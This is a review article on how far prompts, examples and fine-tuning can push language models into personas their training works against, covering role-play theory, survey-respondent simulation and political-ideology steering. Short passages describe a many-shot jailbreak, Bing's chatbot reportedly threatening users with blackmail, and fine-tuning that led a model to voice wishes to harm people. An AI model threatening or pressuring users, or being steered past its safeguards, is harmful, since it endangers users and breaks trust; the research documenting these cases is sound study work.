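# How far prompts and supplied text can push a language model into a persona its training works against

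## What a persona is and how it can conflict with training

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can speak as a particular character if its instructions ask it to. Researchers call that character a persona, meaning an identity with its own knowledge, views and manner. One persona in Sturgeon, Africa and Black's *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is Charles Darwin in about 1882. The instructions set the scene in Victorian England, ask for the prose of a careful and modest naturalist, and limit Darwin's knowledge to natural selection, geology, taxonomy and the natural philosophy of his day. They rule out Mendelian genetics, DNA and all later science, and forbid the model to mention that it is an AI.

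Both demands go against the model's training. It learned from text that often discusses DNA, and its developers then trained it further to give accurate and helpful answers, but a convincing Darwin has to deny knowing what DNA is. How far instructions can push a model into such a persona depends partly on which part of its training the persona conflicts with, so this section describes the stages of training first.

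### Training, prompts and examples

In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The network learns P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. To produce text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It will continue a recipe, a court transcript or an argument on a web forum, and it has no fixed character.

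Post-training turns the base model into a product, usually through curated conversations for the model to imitate, reinforcement learning from human ratings of its answers, and training against a written specification (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *The Assistant Axis*). This process produces the default assistant, the helpful, polite and well-informed persona that a model shows when nobody asks for another. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how close a model is to this default.

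Users and developers can then ask the model to adopt a different persona. The most common tool is the system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation, such as the Darwin description above. Another is in-context examples, which are sample passages or questions with answers whose pattern the model continues. Sturgeon and colleagues used up to 32 questions and answers about a historical figure's life, written in the first person without naming the figure. Both tools are part of the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, and neither changes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

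Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, in this case 300 answers per persona that another model had written in character. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) grant that fine-tuning works, but note that every new persona needs fresh data and another training run, which can damage abilities the model already had. A prompt requires no new data or training, but they argue that an instruction like "act like a child" is shorthand for many constraints on vocabulary, knowledge and reasoning that nobody will write out. The model has to fill in the rest, and post-training has given it a strong tendency to do so with articulate, educated prose.

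### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) begins with how to build a chatbot from a base model alone. The builder writes a short preamble that introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, adds a few sample exchanges laid out like a script, and lets the model continue. Because the model is trained to continue text as human-written text would plausibly continue, the most plausible next line is one that a speaker of that description would say. A preamble describing a Victorian naturalist such as Darwin should therefore lead the model to write what such a person would say.

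They also distinguish the model from an actor. An actor studies one role in advance and commits to it, whereas the model maintains a distribution over characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows that distribution. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a model asked to do the same only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

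A persona is similarly unsettled, because the conversation extends or overwrites its short opening description. A user can lead the model, deliberately or not, into a part its designers never intended. The available parts come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training text. Shanahan and colleagues interpret the odd behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 in this way. The chatbot declared its love for one user and reportedly threatened others with blackmail, which matches two stock characters, the rejected lover and the rogue machine.

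The account also separates the model from the character. A character may be ignorant or mistaken, while the model that produces it has at least the combined capacities of every character it can play. On this view, none of the characters is the model's true self. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot (gets round its safety training with a clever prompt) and it turns abusive, this shows only that the training text can support abusive characters.

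Shanahan and colleagues offer this as a way of talking about chatbots and report no experiment to test it. They take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a character. They concede that a model with a hidden monologue could record its chosen object there. Many assistants now write out reasoning before they answer, so the twenty-questions argument applies to them less cleanly than it did in 2023. The larger limitation is that the account describes base models, while most people who assign a persona today assign it to a post-trained model. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how post-training affects their account, and allow that the distinction between model and character may start to break down.

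### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to that case in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They do not claim the idea is original. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, one can largely predict what a chatbot will do by asking what this character would do.

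The formal statement of the persona selection model uses probability. After pretraining, the network holds a distribution over what the Assistant might be like: helpful, say, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input x with a desired output y and serves as evidence. Characters that would have answered x with y gain weight, and the others lose it. One can write this as Bayes' rule:

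P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

After many post-training examples, the model assigns most of the probability to helpful and honest characters, but the context can still shift that distribution. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a type of jailbreak in which the prompt contains a long series of sample exchanges where an assistant grants harmful requests. In their account, the series is overwhelming evidence that this assistant grants all such requests. If they are right, a persona prompt works the same way, and its success depends on how much evidence a few pages of context can provide against the evidence from post-training.

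Proponents of the persona view draw their best evidence from side effects of fine-tuning. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance stating that the United States has 38 states. Training a model to slip security holes into code led it to produce statements about wanting to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if the model infers what sort of person would write its training examples.

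Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that go with a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pretraining could still push the post-trained model towards the trait. This is good evidence that post-training reuses material from pretraining, but weaker evidence that post-training adds little of its own.

A reader who commented on the persona selection model at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the account could have explained the opposite results too. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the reader argued, so a language model that stayed benign would also have seemed to confirm the account. Predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence. A co-author replied that the code in question looks malicious, and that nobody could have claimed a failed bird-name experiment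 as support. The critic admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. It seems fair to conclude that the account fits several surprising findings, but that most of the explanations came after the results. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) treats the account as still open to test, by examining how much of a post-trained model's behaviour one can understand from its base model.

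Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, and one of their observations shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in the user's voice in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the user's sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the underlying base model typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences can therefore influence text that is not in the Assistant's voice, which matters when the same network is asked to write as someone else. Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier post-training could make models less persona-like, although they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

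Marks and colleagues allow that one persona may enact another, so it is also uncertain what a persona prompt does. A model that speaks as Darwin might be simulating Darwin directly, or it might be simulating the Assistant playing Darwin. In the second case, the Assistant's knowledge and values still shape the model's answers.

### Three kinds of conflict

Political views tend to come in bundles, and a model trained to predict text learns which ones go together. Some committed conservatives want higher taxes, for example, but the word "conservative" makes the opposite view more likely, so the model's prediction leans toward that view. Researchers call a persona incongruous when one of its traits makes another less likely in human survey data. The kind of inference that leads a model from old bird names to the nineteenth century also makes it harder to get the model to portray an unusual individual.

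Darwin's ignorance of DNA conflicts with what the model "knows", meaning what it can answer correctly when asked in the ordinary way. Dong and colleagues told a model to be a six-year-old and asked for the melting point of iron, and it answered 1,538 degrees Celsius. This is competence leakage, in which a persona shows knowledge or skill it should lack. Pretraining supplied most of the knowledge, and post-training adds pressure to display it because developers reward correct answers.

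A cruel or deceitful persona conflicts with the values that developers set in post-training. Pretraining text is full of villains, and Anthropic's *assistant axis* page lists them with heroes and philosophers among the characters a model learns to simulate at that stage. A base model has no trained reason to soften a villain's speech, and a finished chatbot's resistance to playing one comes mostly from later training. If so, models should have much more trouble with villains after post-training, while trouble with unusual combinations of opinions should already be visible before it. Researchers can test this wherever both versions of a model are available.

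One persona can face several of these obstacles at once. The false beliefs that Sturgeon and colleagues collected for their Darwin persona include outdated science and social assumptions of the period that later generations overturned. A faithful Victorian persona may therefore have to lack modern knowledge and voice opinions that post-training discourages.

### Four things a test can measure

Whether a persona worked depends on what the researchers measured. The easiest thing to check is which identity the model gives when asked. Sturgeon and colleagues asked each persona the same five questions, about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life, and sampled five answers to each. Another language model, called a model judge, scored the 25 answers against written criteria to count how many were in character.

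A model can introduce itself as Darwin and then reason like a present-day chatbot, so what it says on a topic has to be measured separately from how it describes itself. To do this, the researchers used open-ended prompts, such as what the persona would do as ruler of the world, and had the judge rate each answer from 0 for a generic assistant to 100 for deeply in character. Survey questions and political questionnaires also measure what the model says on a topic. The ratings reflect the judge's own idea of Darwin, which may be closer to a popular image than to the man.

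Behaving like a persona is more demanding than claiming to be one. Sturgeon and colleagues presented a false claim from the persona's era as something the model had said, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. Similarly, a model playing a weak student would have to get the sum wrong, and one playing a villain would have to do something villainous in the story rather than just say it is wicked.

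Finally, researchers can look at what the model represents internally, for example with a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations and scores a statement as true or false. Marks and colleagues describe a case where this would be useful. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies or a Bob who really doesn't know, and the text it produces might be identical. Similarly, when a model playing Darwin says that he has never heard of DNA, it could be simulating a character who is lying or one who doesn't know.

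## Survey respondents whose views do not fit their group

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5 per cent of self-described liberals and conservatives in a Pew Research Center survey of political attitudes in the United States held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. A language model that can portray only typical liberals and typical conservatives would be wrong about at least one belief for nearly half of these respondents.

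Liu and colleagues called a persona in their test incongruous when its opinion was less likely in its own group than in the opposite group, as with a liberal who wants more military spending. For an opinion s, a group g and the opposite group g′, this means P(s | g) < P(s | g′). A persona was congruous when the reverse held.

### Building and scoring the personas

Each persona combined a group with an opinion. The groups were paired as liberal and conservative, black and white, and male and female. For each pair, Liu and colleagues chose twenty opinions from the questions that most divided the two groups in Pew's American Trends Panel, a recurring survey. They dropped opinions that more than 75 per cent or fewer than 25 per cent of all respondents held, and any that fewer than 5 per cent of either group held. Because of that last filter, every incongruous persona in the test describes a fair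 number of real people.

The prompt gave the model the persona and asked for statements that this person would agree with but others would not. Each opinion appeared in five prompts, one without a group and four that paired it with each of the two groups in both word orders. Each of seven models wrote 50 statements per prompt, for a total of 105,000. The models, now old, were two sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, four versions of Tulu 2 (built on the same Llama 2 base models) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the researchers queried in February 2024.

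GPT-4, the model judge, compared each statement with the assigned opinion and its opposite, and chose the one the statement more likely supported. The steerability score is the percentage of statements for which GPT-4 chose the assigned opinion.

To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers paid people to label 1,200 of the statements. GPT-4's labels matched theirs with an F1 score, which counts both false positives and misses, of 96.3 per cent. Most statements fell on one side, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, so Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. It was 0.808, which is still good. The annotators agreed with one another much less, with average kappas between 0.175 and 0.429 depending on which model had written the statements. Mixed statements caused some of the disagreement. One supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after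 a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 counted it as support for citizenship, while human annotators thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stricter enforcement.

### How much the wrong group label costs

Liu and colleagues report these average steerability scores over the seven models:

| Topic | No group named | Congruous | Incongruous | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
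| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The study's headline figure, 9.7 points, is the mean of the three gaps. The first column also shows that naming the group that usually holds an opinion hardly changed the score, whereas naming the opposite group lowered it. The prompt had stated the opinion outright, but the word "conservative" or "liberal" was sometimes enough to make the model write the group's typical opinion instead.

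The researchers suggest that models overgeneralise from the group label. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model which opinions go together. The gaps also tended to be larger for opinions that divided the groups more sharply, and the size of the division accounts for about a third of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.325).

Still, about three quarters of the statements for incongruous political personas took the assigned side. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 100 to 83.5 on politics but lost only 1.3 points on race and nothing on gender. The model that followed instructions best therefore had the smallest gaps, so 9.7 points is not a fixed property of language models. The test was also easy, with two traits per persona and one statement at a time.

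It's hard to tell from these results how much post-training contributes. Among the larger models, the political gap was 10.7 points for the Tulu 2 version trained only to imitate sample answers, 9.1 for the version also trained on preferred and rejected answers, and 15.6 for Llama 2-Chat. Among the smaller models, the corresponding gaps were 26.2, 24.0 and 14.7 points, so Llama 2-Chat had the smallest gap instead of the largest. All seven models had undergone some post-training, so there is no base model to compare them with.

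### Better steering, less variety

Post-training had clearer effects on steerability overall. Models built on Llama 2 scored an average of 81.1 with imitation training alone, 87.8 with training on preferred and rejected answers, and 90.3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues caution that the developers of Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 used different training data.

The gains were larger for opinions common among liberals and women. Take same-sex marriage. The score for the view that its legality is very good for society was 71.6 with imitation training and 87.0 with human feedback, while the score for the view that it is very bad was 76.8 in both cases. (Prompts that assign a whole ideology raise further problems, which the next section takes up.)

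The models that followed the persona most reliably also produced less varied statements for it. The researchers converted the statements from each prompt into vectors that represent their meaning and averaged the distance between pairs. They put the loss of semantic diversity at up to 58.2 per cent. On the rougher measure of each model's average, Llama 2-Chat scored 22 to 32 per cent below the imitation-trained Tulu 2 of the same size, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower still, at 0.186 against 0.535 for the most varied model. If asked for fifty statements from a conservative, GPT-3.5-Turbo will produce plenty of conservative statements, but many of them will make much the same point.

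Liu and colleagues found that a model's own opinion was little help in predicting where it would resist steering. They gave each model the original multiple-choice question, and the model was easier to steer towards the answer it had chosen only 51.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

A different definition of steerability takes the starting point into account. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) listed statements typical of a trait in the system prompt and asked the model yes-or-no questions about it. For a push in the positive direction, their index is

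(distance from default to extreme − distance from steered to extreme) / distance between the two extremes

where each distance compares distributions of answers. A model that already gives every answer in the requested direction cannot score above zero on this index, but would score 100 on Liu and colleagues' measure. Miehling and colleagues found that many models had limited steerability, partly because their defaults were skewed and partly because they moved more easily in one direction than the other. The two measures answer different questions, and for a survey simulation the first is probably more useful, since what matters there is whether the output matches the persona.

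### Tests on newer models

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tested incongruous personas on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They gave each model a first-person backstory for a Pew respondent and asked it to predict that person's answers in seven subject areas. With a prompt alone, average accuracy was between 27.4 and 28.8 per cent. They then trained small additional components on respondents' answers, leaving the main network unchanged. Part of this training moved the model's internal representation of the persona towards the person's real answer and away from the other options. Accuracy rose to between 37.6 and 40.7 per cent.

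This is an improvement, but the political results look odd. All three prompted models scored exactly 13.8 per cent, and so did the trained Llama model when the researchers removed the part that pulled it towards the real answer. One would expect identical scores if the models gave nearly everyone the same answer. If so, part of the gain may come from no longer repeating that answer rather than from portraying unusual people. The main comparison of congruous and incongruous personas doesn't settle the matter, because it measures wording (overlap with reference text and variety of vocabulary) rather than whether the model took the right side.

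Xiao, Zhang and colleagues used much more detailed personas in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), inventing 1,144 people with 26 traits each, from nationality and political ideology to hobbies. Eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen3 models, played these people while answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, rating 131 moral scenarios and writing self-introductions. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

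The models that followed their assigned personalities most faithfully also exaggerated them. The researchers had assigned each persona a high, neutral or low level of traits such as extraversion, and some models reproduced that ranking very well by pushing the high and low personas to opposite ends of the scale. In Qwen3-32B the two were 13.7 standard deviations apart on average, whereas human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair because ordinary human groups are not selected for extreme traits, but a gap of 13.7 is still far outside anything seen in people.

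On moral questions, however, the same personas' political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers, so the models were mostly ignoring the trait rather than stereotyping it. On average, 89 per cent of the personas' self-introductions mentioned gender, but only 23 per cent mentioned social class. A persona can therefore lose its unusual features when a model exaggerates one trait or neglects the others, and a test that uses only one kind of question may miss one of these problems.

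Xiao and colleagues had discarded 856 of their original 2,000 combinations after checking them for completeness and internal consistency, which may have removed some of the most incongruous people. Further training on role-play didn't help either; it made the simulated population less varied in the two model families they compared. Neither they nor Chu and colleagues tested a general-purpose frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

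### Simulating real people from interviews

A group label plus one opinion leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest. One remedy is to give the model more information about a real person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer spoke to each for about two hours. The participants told their life stories, gave their views on social issues and completed surveys. The researchers then put different parts of each participant's material into a model's prompt and asked it to answer as that participant. The paper first appeared in 2024, but its current results come from Claude Opus 5.5, a much more recent model than any in the tests above.

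The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answer to each target question and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
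| Model given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographic facts, Opus 5.5 did barely better than a rule that gives everyone the most popular answer. A paragraph participants wrote about themselves did not help either. Interviews and survey answers each added about nine points, and together they came within seven points of people's own consistency.

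*Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites 85 per cent accuracy for an earlier version of the interview simulations, but that figure is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations matched. Calculated the same way, the table's interview result is about 87 per cent and its combined result about 92 per cent.

Park and colleagues also tested directly for stereotyping by checking whether a simulation more often matched the actual person or a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on the short self-descriptions matched the demographic prediction more often, by 15.6 percentage points. Those with both the interview and the survey answers matched the person more often, by 3.6 points.

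Another of their measures, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology, bears even more directly on incongruous personas. It was 0.26 in real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the simulations that used the combined material. The liberals and conservatives in the demographic simulations therefore held far more predictable opinions than real ones. The drop to 0.38 is the best evidence that richer sources reduce the stereotype, although the simulated population's opinions still followed ideology more closely than those of real people. The researchers did not include the combined condition or the distortion measures in their original preregistration, so these results deserve a little more caution than the interview results.

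### Why another large test found almost no benefit

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They use "digital twin" to mean a model given detailed information about one real person. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared the twins' answers with the participants' own.

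Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, while models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746 and models told nothing about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so the measure leaves little room to show improvement.

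The extra information showed a larger benefit in correlation, which measures how well the twins rank people on each outcome. Correlation rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full set of answers. The researchers give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might give both a 3, while the full twins give 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

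A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, and the twins also stereotyped. Even with five hundred answers supplied to the model, the twins' responses were closer to those of the demographic simulations (an average difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.252).

The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement with Park and colleagues, who found that the older GPT-4o also gained less from the combined material on some measures. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. Their best correlation with any setup was 0.232.

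The kind of question seems to matter more. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and other survey items also cover. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and enough to infer it for about four more in ten. Many of the outcomes Peng and colleagues measured, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms or willingness to share a particular article, were further from the source material. Park and colleagues also found that the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in five economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with the combined material and 0.27 with demographics. So rich material probably helps when it bears on the question, and otherwise the model probably predicts from the person's group.

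More text alone is not enough, and invented detail may do harm. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a finding that bias grows as researchers add more persona detail written by a language model. This may be because the model fills the backstory with the same stereotypes that the backstory is supposed to correct.

### Fine-tuning and base models

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy more than prompting does if the model also receives information about the individual. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights, on other participants' answers to the target questions. When given interviews and surveys, its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, higher than that of the prompted Opus 5.5. Fine-tuned with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2 per cent.

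Others think that researchers should prompt a different kind of model. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the stereotyping comes from using post-trained assistants. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they treat a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, which they write as a formula:

P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) × P(z | c)

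Here u is the next thing someone says, c is the conversation so far, and the sum runs over possible speakers z. They supply a sample of a real person's dialogue to narrow the mixture to that person. They argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, because developers want one consistent voice.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-based dialogues. The base models assigned real human replies about the same probability as their own output. The post-trained models assigned their own output a much higher probability than the human replies, which suggests that they had moved away from how people write. Base models sometimes went off topic, so the researchers also tried having a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose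 among them. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and diversity.

Their comparisons concern how people talk rather than which opinions they combine, so they do not show whether base models already have trouble with incongruous personas. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested a base model. Xiao and colleagues explain that base models do not reliably follow an instruction to play a persona, so a failure could mean only that the model had not understood the task.

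## Political viewpoints opposed to the model's own lean

Most chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires when they have no assigned persona, and they tend to be liberal on social questions too. Liu and colleagues gave each survey persona one opinion that did not fit its group. A persona on the authoritarian right is a bigger departure because it has to differ from the model's usual answers on dozens of questions.

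Researchers disagree about whether the lean comes from the text used in pretraining or from the people whose ratings guide post-training. Every model in the controlled tests below had gone through both stages, so the tests show how far a prompt can move a finished assistant but not which stage of training makes it hard to move.

### Adding an ideology to a persona

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement is answered on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The answers are weighted and summed to give two scores between −10 and +10, one on an economic axis from left to right and one on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. "Libertarian"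 here means opposed to authority over people's lives, whatever the person thinks about markets.

The researchers took 200,000 short invented descriptions of people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had seven models complete the test as each person. Then they inserted either "a right leaning authoritarian" or "a left leaning libertarian" at the start of every description and ran the test again, so they could compare each persona's answers before and after the change.

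Without a political label, most personas fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, whichever model played them. The descriptions still had some effect, as personas with business occupations were further right on economics than average and those interested in history were further left.

The labels moved the average scores as follows, where a plus sign means further right or more authoritarian:

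| Model | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
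| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model to the right on economics and made it more authoritarian. The left-libertarian label made every model more libertarian, but it also moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under the left-libertarian label than under the right-authoritarian one.

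The wording of the task instructions probably doesn't explain this. Rewording them without changing their meaning moved Qwen2.5 7B's average economic score by only about 0.19 points. My best guess is that the word "libertarian" is responsible, because in American English it usually suggests support for free markets. A small model may give that word more weight than the "left leaning" in front of it. Bernardelle and colleagues did not test this, but a prompt that described the same views without the word would be an easy check.

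They also tried 100 of the personas on GPT-5.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. Both labels moved it as intended, and the right-authoritarian label moved it further. The check was small and exploratory, but it suggests that the difference between the two labels' effects is not confined to models with public weights.

### How much the starting point explains

A model that already leans left has less room to move left than right. If its economic score is −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, it can move at most 6 points left or 14 points right. If a left-wing prompt and a right-wing prompt each move it halfway to the end of the scale, it shifts 3 points left or 7 points right. The rightward shift is more than twice as large, even though the two prompts are equally effective.

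The larger models may have moved so little under the left-libertarian label because they had little room to move further left. That doesn't explain why three small models moved away from that position, since a model with little room on the left should move slightly left or stay where it is.

Two audits are detailed enough to check the idea further. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave political system prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Their 70-question survey scores answers from 0 to 100 on each of four axes. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the Political Compass Test on eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families.

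Dividing the distance a model moved by the distance it could have moved gives a fairer comparison than the raw shift:

| Test | Persona | Start | End | Distance moved | Share of the available distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, economic axis | Marxist | −2.73 | −7.42 | 4.69 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B, economic axis | Laissez-faire | −2.73 | +6.94 | 9.67 | 76% |
| Seven commercial models, liberty axis | Extreme libertarian | 56 | 85 | 29 | 67% |
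| Seven commercial models, liberty axis | Extreme authoritarian | 56 | 6 | 50 | 89% |

Gemma 3 12B moved about twice as far right as left, but it covered a fairly similar share of the available distance in each direction, so its starting point explains most of the difference. The commercial models are harder to explain this way because they started near the middle of the authoritarian-libertarian axis, with almost equal room to move either way. The authoritarian persona still moved them much closer to its end of the scale than the libertarian persona did to the other end.

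Bućan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the models' starting point and see no sign that models comply more readily in one direction. Their economic results support this. The most extreme right-wing persona moved the models further than the most extreme left-wing one (52 points against 38, measured over two axes together), but the left-wing persona finished closer to its target (7.9 points away against 11.5). On the liberty axis, however, their averages show a gap that the starting point doesn't explain. The authoritarian prompt, which opens with "Order sanctified, control as salvation", may have been more forceful, and nobody has checked that the libertarian prompt is equally strong.

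Besides distance, a persona can be judged by how often the model's answers fall on the persona's side of each statement. Debevc and colleagues measured this share, which would be 50 per cent for a model that ignored the statements. With no persona, Gemma 3 27B gave left-wing answers to 71 per cent of the economic statements and right-wing answers to the other 29 per cent. It gave left-wing answers to 84 per cent as a left-wing libertarian and right-wing answers to 77 per cent as a right-wing authoritarian.

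The right-wing prompt changed far more answers than the left-wing prompt, but the left-wing persona was still more accurate. This was true on both axes for all seven models larger than Gemma 3 1B. The finding that models are easier to steer to the right therefore means that right-wing prompts change more of their answers, not that the models portray right-wing characters more accurately.

### Stronger wording

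Bućan and colleagues wrote twelve personas: an economic left-winger, an economic right-winger, a social libertarian and a social authoritarian, each in a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version. Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model as "you". The researchers asked every model every question ten times per persona and ten times with no persona, which produced 63,700 answers.

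All seven models shifted substantially. Averaged over the twelve personas, the combined shift on the economic and social axes ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 33.3 for Kimi K2. GPT-5 shifted 31.4 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 29.2 and Grok 4.3 28.8. Neighbouring models' margins of error overlap, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

The choice of persona accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent of either. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum. The small effect of the model is more informative, since it would have been larger if one model's scores had stayed the same whatever the persona.

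A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points, while the four extreme political personas moved it by an average of 37.8 points, so prompt length does not explain the larger shifts.

More extreme wording did not always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models scored further left on economics with the middle version of the left-wing persona than with the extreme one. A shift to neutral answers does not explain this, because only 1.9 per cent of responses were neutral under the extreme persona, compared with 37.9 per cent without any persona. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training might limit the most radical answers, but they also allow that the questionnaire may be unable to register views that radical. For example, a revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might well disagree with a proposal to regulate them, and a questionnaire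 could score that answer as more right-wing.

Extreme prompts also made the models' answers shift in more similar ways. The researchers calculated how far each answer shifted and correlated these shifts between models. The average correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46 for the moderate personas and between 0.66 and 0.81 for the extreme ones. Strong wording may call up a stereotype that all the models learned from similar text, although the answers alone can't confirm this.

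In two smaller experiments, the researchers specified positions on the economic and social axes at once. Every model came 5.8 to 12.9 points closer to familiar pairings, such as left-wing and progressive, than to unfamiliar ones, such as left-wing and traditional. Models have similar trouble with incongruous survey personas, though the questionnaire itself may also tie the two axes together.

The other experiment used personas that paired a position on economics with one on the liberty axis. Qwen3.6 Max, Grok 4.3, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 reached all four combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite mostly answered close to their defaults, even though they had moved a long way when the persona concerned only one axis. A single strong trait is evidently easier for a model to adopt than a pair, and an audit that used only single traits would have missed the difference.

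### Labels and detailed descriptions

Debevc and colleagues used a short ideological label in half of their prompts and several sentences describing the persona's economic and social principles in the other half. They also varied the wording and the order of the options, used 14 languages, and sampled 300 combinations of these features for each model and persona.

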